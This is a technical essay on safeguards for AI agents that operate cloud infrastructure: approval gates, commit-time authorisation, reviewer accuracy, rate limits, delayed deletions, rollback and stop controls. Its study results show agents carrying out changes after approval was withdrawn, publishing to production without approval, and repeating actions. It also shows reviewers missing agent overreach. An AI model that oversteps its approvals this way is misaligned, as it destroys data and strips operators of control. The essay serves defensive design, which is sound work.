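Real products have left out some of these. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product could do something the approval had never covered. For example, one flaw let approval to run a command in one directory work in another, and another hid some of the command's arguments from the approval dialogue. In the other five, an approval remained valid after something relevant had changed,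 such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

The approver also has to see what the approval covers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a display that trusted software produces separately from the agent's explanation. One simulated approver always decided from the agent's text if there was any, so the trusted display protected this approver only after the system removed that text. For a volume deletion, the display could show the volume's name, its environment, the servers that use it and the date of its latest snapshot, all read directly from the control plane. Leaving out the agent's reasons makes the request harder to understand, but it also prevents the agent from persuading the approver with a confident but mistaken explanation.

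### When something changes between approval and execution

Consider an old production volume that no server is using:

- At 14:00, the agent asks for permission to delete it.
- At 14:02, an engineer approves the deletion until 14:30.
- At 14:05, a colleague says that the auditors need the data, and the engineer withdraws the approval.
- At 14:06, the agent, which last read the approval at 14:02, sends the deletion command.

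AWS checks whether the agent's role permits the deletion and whether the volume is detached, but it doesn't check approvals recorded in another system. Both conditions still hold, so AWS deletes the volume. It would have refused if the colleague had attached the volume to a server instead.

The target can change too. Suppose the engineer approved deleting "the volume labelled old-reports", and at 14:05 somebody moved that label to another volume. The approval would still be valid, but the agent would delete the wrong data. Specifying the volume by its identifier in the approval avoids this.

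Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorisation. At the moment a service makes a change, it must have at least one complete and current justification for that exact change. The justification includes an approval that is still in force, the facts the approval depended on, completion of any required earlier steps, a match between the approval and the request, and permission to use the chosen route.

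A single justification has to meet all these conditions. Suppose an engineer gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the engineer gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A program that checks each condition separately could let the change through because approval 3 is live and approval 4 names the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8.

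The service also has to check the justification and make the change in one indivisible operation, or the approval could lapse between the two. If one service keeps the approvals and another holds the resource, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so a long-lived reservation would again allow a change after its approval had ended.

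To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact on which it depended. Each model faced 36 such attempts without any enforced check in each of three settings. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change:

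| Model | No notice of the change | Notice given | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests. The agents could not see some of the changes, so the first column does not measure disobedience. The status column is more informative because every agent could have checked. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 attempts, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12. The stronger models almost always obeyed a withdrawal when told about it, but most did not reliably look for one.

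In another test, agents were asked to fix bugs in a program and publish the result to production, but their approval was withdrawn before they published. Without a check on the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 attempts, and all the published code passed its tests. With the check, none of the attempts to publish to production succeeded. In 11 of 12 attempts, the agent then published to staging, which had its own approval and was named in the instructions as the alternative. A last-minute refusal therefore need not end the work if the agent has a permitted alternative.

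Santos-Grueiro's checking program, CommitGate, adds little delay. When requests arrived one at a time, its admission step took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that checked the same evidence, measured as the mean difference between median times. This difference isn't the full delay of the arrangement. The whole path, including the reservation, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the minutes a person may take to approve something.

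When 16 workers tried to change the same target at once, at most one succeeded, because the first change made the other 15 approvals out of date. A company with many agents working on one system would have to renew approvals often or make the agents take turns.

A cloud customer can't insert this check into AWS's deletion operation, but a gateway can check the approval just before it forwards the command, which reduces the gap from minutes to a fraction of a second. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, such a recheck stopped changes whose approval had already lapsed but missed cases where approval was withdrawn afterwards. The recheck also covers only the facts listed in the policy.

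### One approval, several executions

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's request to launch ten servers. The cloud provider launches them, but its reply gets lost. The agent treats the missing reply as a failure and sends the command again, so the company now has twenty servers from one approval.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat themselves like this. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome uncertain in four different ways, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents asked for an equivalent action again in 39.8 per cent of them:

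| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs in which the agent repeated the action |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

Single-use tokens don't solve this problem. The issuer rejects the old token but creates a new one for the repeated request, and the action runs again. Xu and colleagues instead tie the limit to the approval:

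1. When the user approves an action, the issuer stores the action, the approval and the number of permitted executions in a permanent record.
2. A repeated request retrieves this record and doesn't create a new allowance.
3. Before execution, the issuer marks one execution as "prepared" and gives it a fixed key.
4. If the reply gets lost, the agent can retry only with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the earlier result without acting again.

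In 12,000 tests that stopped and restarted the process at awkward moments, the system produced no duplicate effects as long as the service recognised the key. Duplicates returned when the service ignored it. AWS accepts such a key when a customer launches servers, but a company's own scripts may have no equivalent.

The system also has to recognise when two differently worded commands mean the same thing. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent commands that went unrecognised from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent. An agent with a shell would need such rules for a very large number of commands.

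The record of an approval's use has to be outside the agent's conversation, because a host program may shorten the conversation or roll it back after a failure. This could remove the evidence that an approval was used but leave the approval itself in the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping approvals and their execution counts in a store that the agent can't modify. For each action, it recommends logging the tool and its arguments, the origin of the inputs, the approval's identifier, the number of times the approval has been used, and the time.

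Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained deliberate faults such as a reused approval. The full records revealed 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 per cent for a log of tool calls alone. They designed both the faults and the records, so the gap would probably be smaller in real operations.

### How well do people catch dangerous commands?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93 per cent. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging that requires knowing how they respond to dangerous commands.

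Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

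Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the automatic reviewer. The testers also had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own production system is at risk. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, while a command with the wrong volume identifier looks almost the same as the correct command. The 13.6 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high for infrastructure work.

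The effect of these differences is easier to see over time. If a company's agents make 200 approval requests a day and 1 in 500 is harmful, the company gets a harmful request every two and a half days on average.

| Reviewer | Share of harmful requests caught | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2.5 days |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 2.6 days |
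| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 2.9 days |
| A weak reviewer (invented) | 20% | About 3 days |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer | 89% | About 23 days |
| A careful reviewer (invented) | 90% | 25 days |

A reviewer as tired as the testers near the end of their sessions would be little better than no reviewer, and a log full of approvals might give the company false confidence.

People did better in an independent experiment, but still let many unwanted actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of these actions.

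Some of these approvals may reflect what the participants wanted. Most were happy for the agent to call the airport, although nobody had asked it to. Operations engineers know more about the commands they review, but they also review many more than 18, so the rate may not apply to them.

Participants in one group could set a rule in advance for each type of action: "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 66.8 per cent of the unwanted actions they were then asked about. Infrastructure administrators should decide in advance which actions to forbid, because "ask" may only postpone the decision until somebody is in a hurry.

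Expertise doesn't solve the problem if a mistake leaves no visible trace. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken and sometimes wrong in ways that raised no error. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. They made generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, or misread evidence of it. Similarly, checking the format of a deletion command won't show an approver that it targets the wrong volume.

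A company can test its own approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that will not run whatever they answer, and counting how many refuse it. This gives a value for *c* in the rule for placing gates, and is more informative than the share of requests that people approve.

### Can a model review the commands instead?

Auto mode's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't persuade the reviewer, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A fast first check flags suspicious commands, and the reviewer then examines them more carefully.

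The reviewer missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The reviewer also raised false alarms on 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary commands from Anthropic's employees. At that rate, the imaginary company with 200 requests a day would get nearly one false alarm a day, or roughly two for every harmful command caught.

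In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's history. An operations team can expect the same problem with requests such as "clear the stuck volume". The reviewer also doesn't receive tool results, so it can't see where an identifier came from and may be unable to tell a staging volume from a production one unless the gate looks up the volume's details.

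A model can be better at reviewing tasks than at carrying them out safely. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-using agents harmful tasks, and separately asked the same models whether to stop or proceed. Across five configurations, the models answered "stop" on 62 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks, but as agents they carried out 18 to 79 per cent of them. Even a separate review by the same model can therefore catch some mistakes. But when a model answered "proceed", it nearly always carried out the task as an agent too, so it is a poor check for harms it fails to detect. These figures don't measure how many legitimate commands such a reviewer would delay.

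Adding a person to an automatic reviewer may help less than one would expect. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, up from 89 per cent for the automatic reviewer alone. This result is a reason not to send a person every command that the automatic reviewer has passed. It is weaker evidence about whether a colleague would catch a mistake when examining one deletion with the volume's details on the screen.

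Among sessions its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The mode may not explain the difference, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions and people may choose different modes for different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice fits its other results only if those users review more carefully than the testers did.

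### Waiting during an outage

The cost of waiting, *W*, rises sharply when a service is down. If an outage costs a company $1,000 a minute and it takes ten minutes to reach an approver, each command that waits for approval costs the company $10,000.

Suppose 1 in 100 of the restarts an agent proposes is harmful, a harmful restart costs $20,000, and the approver catches half of the harmful ones. Requiring approval then prevents an average loss of $100 per proposed restart, so the agent should restart the service without waiting. If wrongly deleting a production volume costs $5 million, requiring approval prevents an average loss of $25,000 per proposed deletion at the same rates, and is worth the delay.

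The second result depends on how many harmful deletions the approver catches. If she catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the gate prevents an average loss of $6,800 and costs more than it saves. The agent still shouldn't be free to delete volumes, because each deletion would carry an expected loss of $50,000. The company should either improve the review or forbid the deletion and have the agent look for a reversible repair.

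The company can shorten the wait while still requiring approval. It can approve known remedies in advance, such as moving traffic to a particular standby system, and have an approver on call alongside the engineer who handles the outage. While the agent waits, it can gather the evidence the approver will need and carry out reversible steps.

Sometimes the approval system is itself down, or nobody answers. For these cases a company needs emergency access, like the "breakglass" mechanism at Google. An arrangement for a team that uses agents could work like this:

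1. An engineer signs in under her own name, confirms her identity a second time and gives a reason.
2. The system grants her an emergency role for 30 minutes and alerts her colleagues at once.
3. A log that neither she nor the agent can alter records every command.
4. The role expires by itself, and a colleague reviews the commands on the next working day.

The agent should not have this role, but it can still suggest commands for the engineer to read and run herself. Claude Code's bypass mode shows how common an exception can become when a single setting enables it, so the later review matters.

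### Do gates remove the benefit of using agents?

Waiting for a person's approval makes an agent much slower, and a company that has to staff approvals all night may find the agent is not worth buying. The usual reply is that only a few commands need approval, and the available figures support this, at least by number of commands. In the SREGym tests on simulated failures, most of the agents' tool calls only read information. On Anthropic's ordinary traffic, even the cautious first check flagged only 8.5 per cent of harmless commands. That traffic came from software development, though, and operations work probably contains more risky commands.

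But the number of gated commands is a poor measure of the delay, because the command that waits may be the repair itself. If a service fails at three in the morning, an agent might find the fault in 3 minutes, then wait 15 minutes for an engineer to wake up and approve the repair. The outage would last 18 minutes instead of 3. Without the agent, the engineer would still need 15 minutes to get started and perhaps another 30 to find the fault, so the outage would last 45 minutes. In this example, waiting for approval loses about a third of the time the agent could have saved.

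Sending fewer requests to a human reviewer also leaves more time for each decision. A reviewer who gets 200 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. If rules and an automatic reviewer reduce the requests to ten, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes.

She might not use those five minutes. In Yan's experiment, an automatic reviewer approved eight harmless actions for one group and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for those who decided on all 18 actions. Yet they approved 46.1 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the other group. Fewer prompts alone did not make people more cautious. The approver also needs information that can reveal the mistake, such as which servers use the volume.

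Approving each command separately fails when a task consists mainly of dangerous commands. If an agent has to delete 400 old volumes, 400 prompts would wear out any engineer, and few people would read a list of 400 identifiers to the end. The engineer could instead review the rule that selected the volumes, such as "no server has used this volume for a year". A program can then check every volume against that rule, and the engineer can examine the exceptions one by one.

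## What limits the damage when an authorised command is wrong?

A wrong command can come from a known operator, stay within that operator's permissions and have an engineer's approval. The damage then depends on how fast and how far its effects spread, and on whether anyone can reverse them. Companies limited this kind of damage before they had AI agents, because people and ordinary software also send wrong commands.

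### Limits on rate and quantity

On 28 February 2017, a member of the team that runs S3, Amazon's file storage service, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, this person was authorised to do the work and was following an established playbook. They ran a command to remove a small number of servers, but one of its inputs was wrong, so it removed many more. Two other parts of S3 relied on those servers and needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

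AWS responded by changing the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave part of the service below its minimum capacity. Slower removal reduces the harm done before somebody can interrupt, and the minimum works even if nobody notices the mistake. Neither limit depends on knowing how many servers the operator meant to remove, so both would work just as well against an agent that chose the wrong number.

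Stock trading has a longer history of limits on commands sent at machine speed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial threshold. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

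Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed what can happen without working limits. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. Old code on that server no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded. On 1 August 2012, it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

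The rule was already in force, and Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. But nothing connected that limit to the router. Staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which built up at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, even a $100 million limit that automatically blocked new orders would have stopped the router in less than a minute.

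Knight's other systems checked orders before they reached the router, but the router created the faulty orders after those checks. An infrastructure company can make the same mistake by checking only the engineer's request or the agent's first command. If that command starts a script that loops over every volume, the script repeats the error on each one without another check. The limit therefore has to apply at the last point before commands reach the control plane.

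### A limit for the staging volumes

In the staging example, a gateway that holds the agent's credential could apply these limits:

```
all agents together, in any hour:
    delete or forcibly detach at most 3 volumes
    affect at most 500 GB of data

each running service:
    keep at least 2 working copies of its data

when a command would break a limit:
    refuse it and alert the engineer on call
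```

With a limit of three volume deletions an hour, an agent that sent two deletions a second would delete three volumes in ten minutes instead of 1,200. The hourly limits cover all agents together because 120 agents with separate limits of three could delete 360 volumes an hour.

An agent could still do serious harm without reaching any of these limits:

| What the agent does | Why the limits allow it | What would help |
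|---|---|---|
| Deletes a small volume with the only copy of last year's invoices | It is one volume, and no running service uses it | A delay before deletion, or a backup |
| Deletes three volumes an hour all night | Every hour is within the limit | A daily limit as well |
| Empties a database through a database client | The command doesn't pass through the gateway | Restricted database permissions and a backup |
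| Copies a wrong setting to every server | The limits count volumes, not settings | Changing a few servers at a time |

The limits also slow legitimate work. Deleting 400 old volumes at three an hour would take more than five days. An engineer who has reviewed the whole batch could raise the limit for those volumes only.

### Deletions that take effect later

A quantity limit will not stop a single disastrous deletion like the one at PocketOS, but a delay can make it reversible. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that the 48-hour delay on deletions made in its dashboard now also applied to those made through its programming interface (API).

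Railway knew that API and dashboard deletions worked differently before PocketOS lost its data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation says, and that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made through the dashboard.

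Human interfaces often have protections that APIs lack, because designers expect people to click the wrong thing. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts relied on Railway's API to execute authenticated commands immediately. Immediate execution is reasonable when an engineer has written and tested the script beforehand. An agent uses the same API but decides during the task what to delete, so its commands have neither the protections built for people nor the earlier testing that a script receives.

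When a company moves its protections from the dashboard to the API, a 48-hour delay works better than a confirmation field, because an agent can fill in the field by itself but can't shorten the delay. Other providers may offer no such delay. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, for example, warns customers that a deletion through its API cannot be undone.

Delaying deletion protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. On Railway, a volume awaiting deletion is effectively frozen, and operations such as attaching it or browsing its files don't work normally, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. An agent that deletes the wrong production volume can therefore still cause an outage, though a much shorter one than if somebody had to rebuild the data.

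The delay can also look like a failure. In another forum thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reports deleting a volume, seeing it still listed, and repeatedly resending the command. An agent might make the same mistake and then try a more powerful command. The API's response should therefore include confirmation that the deletion is scheduled and the time it will become permanent.

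Railway's 48-hour window for restoring a deleted volume may be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on Friday evening, the data will be gone by Sunday evening, perhaps before anybody needs it. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, but somebody has to read the email. Nobody can shorten the window, according to a reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), which helps because an agent can't skip the wait to finish its clean-up.

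### Snapshots and backups

A backup has to survive the command that destroys the original. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. A backup kept elsewhere is still at risk if the same credential can delete both copies. It is safer to let the agent's role create backups but not delete them or shorten their retention period, and to reserve those last two permissions for an identity in a separate account.

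Restoring a backup can destroy newer work. Suppose an agent damages the shop's database at 14:00 and somebody notices at 16:00. Restoring a snapshot from 13:55 would repair the damage but erase two hours of customers' orders. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this problem on small text files. Restoring the whole file erased another person's later edits. Merging the versions preserved later edits to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed.

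Waghmare and Sufi call an action fully reversible only if the company has a complete record of the earlier state, the operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The second condition conflicts with keeping backups out of the agent's reach, so a company can give the agent a snapshot for quick repairs and keep another copy that only people can restore or delete.

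Recovery also needs practice. AWS had a way to restart the damaged parts of S3 in 2017, but the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected because the service had grown so much since its last restart.

### Undoing a failed repair automatically

Databases have long used transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply this idea to agents that repair cloud services without human help. One agent makes the repairs, and a simple program can reverse them. Each attempt works as follows:

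1. STRATUS records the system's state and calculates how severe the problem is.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, during which no other agent may change the system.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the program reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the changes stay.

The severity score is

μ = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

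where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* express how much each one matters. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with two upgrades in which the agent shuts down a service, changes its software and starts it again:

| Upgrade | Severity before | During | After the commands | Decision | Final severity |
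|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software | 15 | 22 | 11 | Keep | 11 |
| Faulty software | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo | 15 |

Each attempt either lowers the severity or leaves it unchanged, so any number of attempts should leave the system no worse than at the start. This guarantee assumes that the undo works perfectly and that nothing else changes the system in the meantime. It also covers only the state after each attempt, so customers would still experience the faulty upgrade while its severity was 30.

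The score can also miss serious damage. If the repair agent deleted a detached production volume containing old records, no alert would sound and no machine would become unhealthy, so the severity would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. As a separate safeguard for such cases, STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

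Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in one benchmark. It solved only two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo the failed repair first. The benchmark is small, but the difference is large, and a plausible explanation is that a failed repair can make the next one harder. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems in ITBench, but this result is less convincing. In eight ITBench problems, it cleared the simulated fault by restarting the failing parts, which would not fix a real misconfiguration.

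Later results with a stronger model are mixed. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STRATUS, tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired 78.5 per cent of the failures, compared with 75.6 per cent for Claude Code using the same model, and they attribute STRATUS's result to its ability to undo and retry. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1 per cent, while Claude Code's was 76.3 per cent. They found that such disturbances mislead agents about the cause of a failure. A disturbance might also raise the severity score and make STRATUS undo a good repair, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not include a version of STRATUS without undo, so it is unclear how much undo still adds.

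*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews practices for making agents reliable, including rollback, and finds that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than production systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Reversing a command doesn't always undo its effects. If an agent opens a database to the internet, closing it again doesn't retrieve the data that strangers have copied. If an agent switches off a data centre's cooling, switching it back on doesn't repair equipment that has overheated. An agent also can't take back an email it has sent. In these cases, the company can only compensate for the effect, for example by changing leaked passwords or sending a correction.

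*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by whether the company can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation for those it can't. A review by Waghmare and Sufi shows that this classification is difficult. Sufi, assisted by an AI system, rated 148 tools by how reversible their effects are. Only 75 ratings matched the draft list, and 67 were more cautious. Sufi wasn't an independent reviewer, but the disagreements show that a tool's label may depend on assumptions about who can restore the data or who has seen it.

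This uncertainty makes the default important. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that looks for a compensating action for every tool and, if it finds none, assumes that the tool has no side effects. The system would therefore treat an email tool as having no side effects if nobody had specified how to compensate for its messages. For infrastructure, it is safer to treat a command with no known undo as irreversible, as STRATUS does.

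The screen that engineers use to reverse an agent's work should show which effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends marking these effects before a rollback and never presenting them as undone. Otherwise, an engineer might restore a database after a leak and think the incident is over.

### Changing one part at a time

A staged rollout limits how far a mistake spreads. If an agent wants to change a setting on 100 servers, the deployment program could change one server, wait ten minutes, change another ten, wait again and then change the rest. It would check error rates and response times before each stage and stop if they had worsened. A fault that showed up five minutes after the first change would affect one server, and one that showed up after fifteen minutes would affect eleven.

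The deployment program should enforce the stages and measure the results, because an agent that believes its change is correct may explain away a warning. The stages should also match partitions that contain failures. AWS divides its services into small partitions called cells, partly so that a failure affects fewer customers. If an agent can change every cell at once, one mistake can affect them all, so its credential should cover only one cell at a time.

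Knight introduced its new router software in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July 2012. But the trading programme that needed the software didn't start until 1 August, so no orders that could expose the fault arrived during the earlier stages. Each stage of a rollout needs real or simulated work that uses the changed part of the system.

A warning also has to lead to action. Before the market opened on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about an error connected with the router. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. If a similar message had automatically stopped the rollout, Knight could have found the fault before trading began.

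Some mistakes don't affect the usual health measurements. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, warn that an agent's failure can leave a service running and apparently healthy while its behaviour is unsafe. If an agent switched off backups or made a private database public, customers might not notice. The deployment program should therefore also check conditions such as "no database has a public address" at every stage.

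### Stopping one agent or all of them

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router, and its staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse. When an agent can send many commands a minute, it is likewise safer to stop its changes before looking for the cause.

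The gateway can do this by refusing the agent's changes but still letting it read, so that it can help engineers work out what it has done. Ending the agent's process is less reliable on its own, because a script the agent started may still be running with the same credential. A company may have to both block changes at the gateway and end the process.

Stopping an agent halfway through a repair can also cause harm. In the STRATUS upgrade example, the agent shuts down every copy of a service before changing the software. If someone stopped everything at that point, the service would stay down. Engineers should normally let the undo program finish, but they must be able to stop it too, because reversing changes can make matters worse, as it did at Knight.

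If one agent has misread a volume's identifier, stopping that agent is enough. But if the error comes from instructions that many agents share, the others will probably repeat it, so the company should stop all the agents that use those instructions. This may interrupt agents in the middle of useful repairs, so engineers need to be available to take over. The whole group could stop automatically at a limit such as three refused deletions by different agents within ten minutes.

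The stop control must work when other systems don't. During the S3 outage, AWS couldn't update individual entries on its public status page for two hours because the page's administration console relied on S3. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns that an agent, its override and the backup application may all depend on the same identity service. If that service fails, staff may not be able to sign in to stop an agent that still holds a valid credential. A company can find such a dependency by switching off the identity service in a drill and trying to stop an agent.

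### Repeating commands after an outage

An outage can leave many agents unable to tell whether their last commands worked. Eurasia Review discusses this risk in an article about a Microsoft 365 outage that lasted about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026 and was unrelated to agents. In its invented example, a hospital's agent orders medical supplies but never receives confirmation. Retrying without checking whether the first order went through would bring a second shipment.

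Many agents retrying together can also prevent a service from recovering. In one failure simulated by Clark and colleagues, a service received 3,000 requests a second. Each request had a time limit of 50 milliseconds and could be retried up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power made the requests time out together. Retries could in principle raise the load to 93,000 requests a second, and the overload continued after the shortage had ended. Agents should therefore wait longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation so that they don't all retry at once.

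A unique request identifier stops retries from repeating an action if the sender uses the same identifier for every retry and the service recognises it, as in Xu and colleagues' system. Without one, a sender can easily ensure an action happens at most once, by never repeating the request, or at least once, by repeating it until a confirmation arrives. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that ensuring it happens exactly once is harder.

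AWS calls this identifier a client token in requests to launch servers. Jeff Barr of AWS explains that the service returns an error if a later request reuses the token with different parameters. That error is useful with agents because a model may write a slightly different command when it retries. Some other commands, such as permanently shutting down named servers, need no token because they are safe to repeat by default, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*.

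The wording of a task can make it unsafe to repeat. Repeating "delete volume A" can't delete a second volume, but repeating "delete the oldest volume" can, because a different volume is the oldest after the first deletion. Similarly, repeating "add five servers" adds five more each time, while repeating "set the number of servers to ten" leaves the total at ten. The host program should determine the exact target before the first attempt and use it for every retry.

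It should also create the identifier, since a model that restarts the task might invent a new one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. A retry in the next period, or by a replacement agent, would get a different identifier, so the command could run twice. Tying the identifier to the original approval avoids both problems.

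Services store identifiers for a limited time. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps them for 24 hours by default, so an agent's retry after an outage as long as Microsoft's could arrive after its identifier has expired. If the identifier has expired or the service never supported one, the agent should check whether the action succeeded before repeating it. This prevents most duplicates, but a slow first request may still succeed just after the check.

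Restoring the agent itself from a saved copy creates a similar risk. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes earlier research on restored agents that repeat completed actions or regain authority they have already used up. The record of completed actions, like the record of used approvals, should therefore be kept outside the agent.

After an outage, a company could bring its agents back in this order:

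1. All agents return with read access only.
2. Each agent compares its unfinished tasks with the control plane's records and lists the commands whose outcome is unclear.
3. A program checks whether the approvals for the remaining commands are still valid.
4. Engineers settle the unclear cases and restore permission to make changes, a few agents at a time.

These steps are still needed after the provider announces that its service has recovered. In October 2025, the first of three periods of disruption in a large AWS outage ended at 2:40 in the morning, but customers had further problems until 2:20 in the afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. After the Microsoft outage, the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checking them. Residents could still pay bills at the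 counter. A company that can make repairs only through its agents has no such alternative, so it would have to check the most urgent tasks first and delay the rest.
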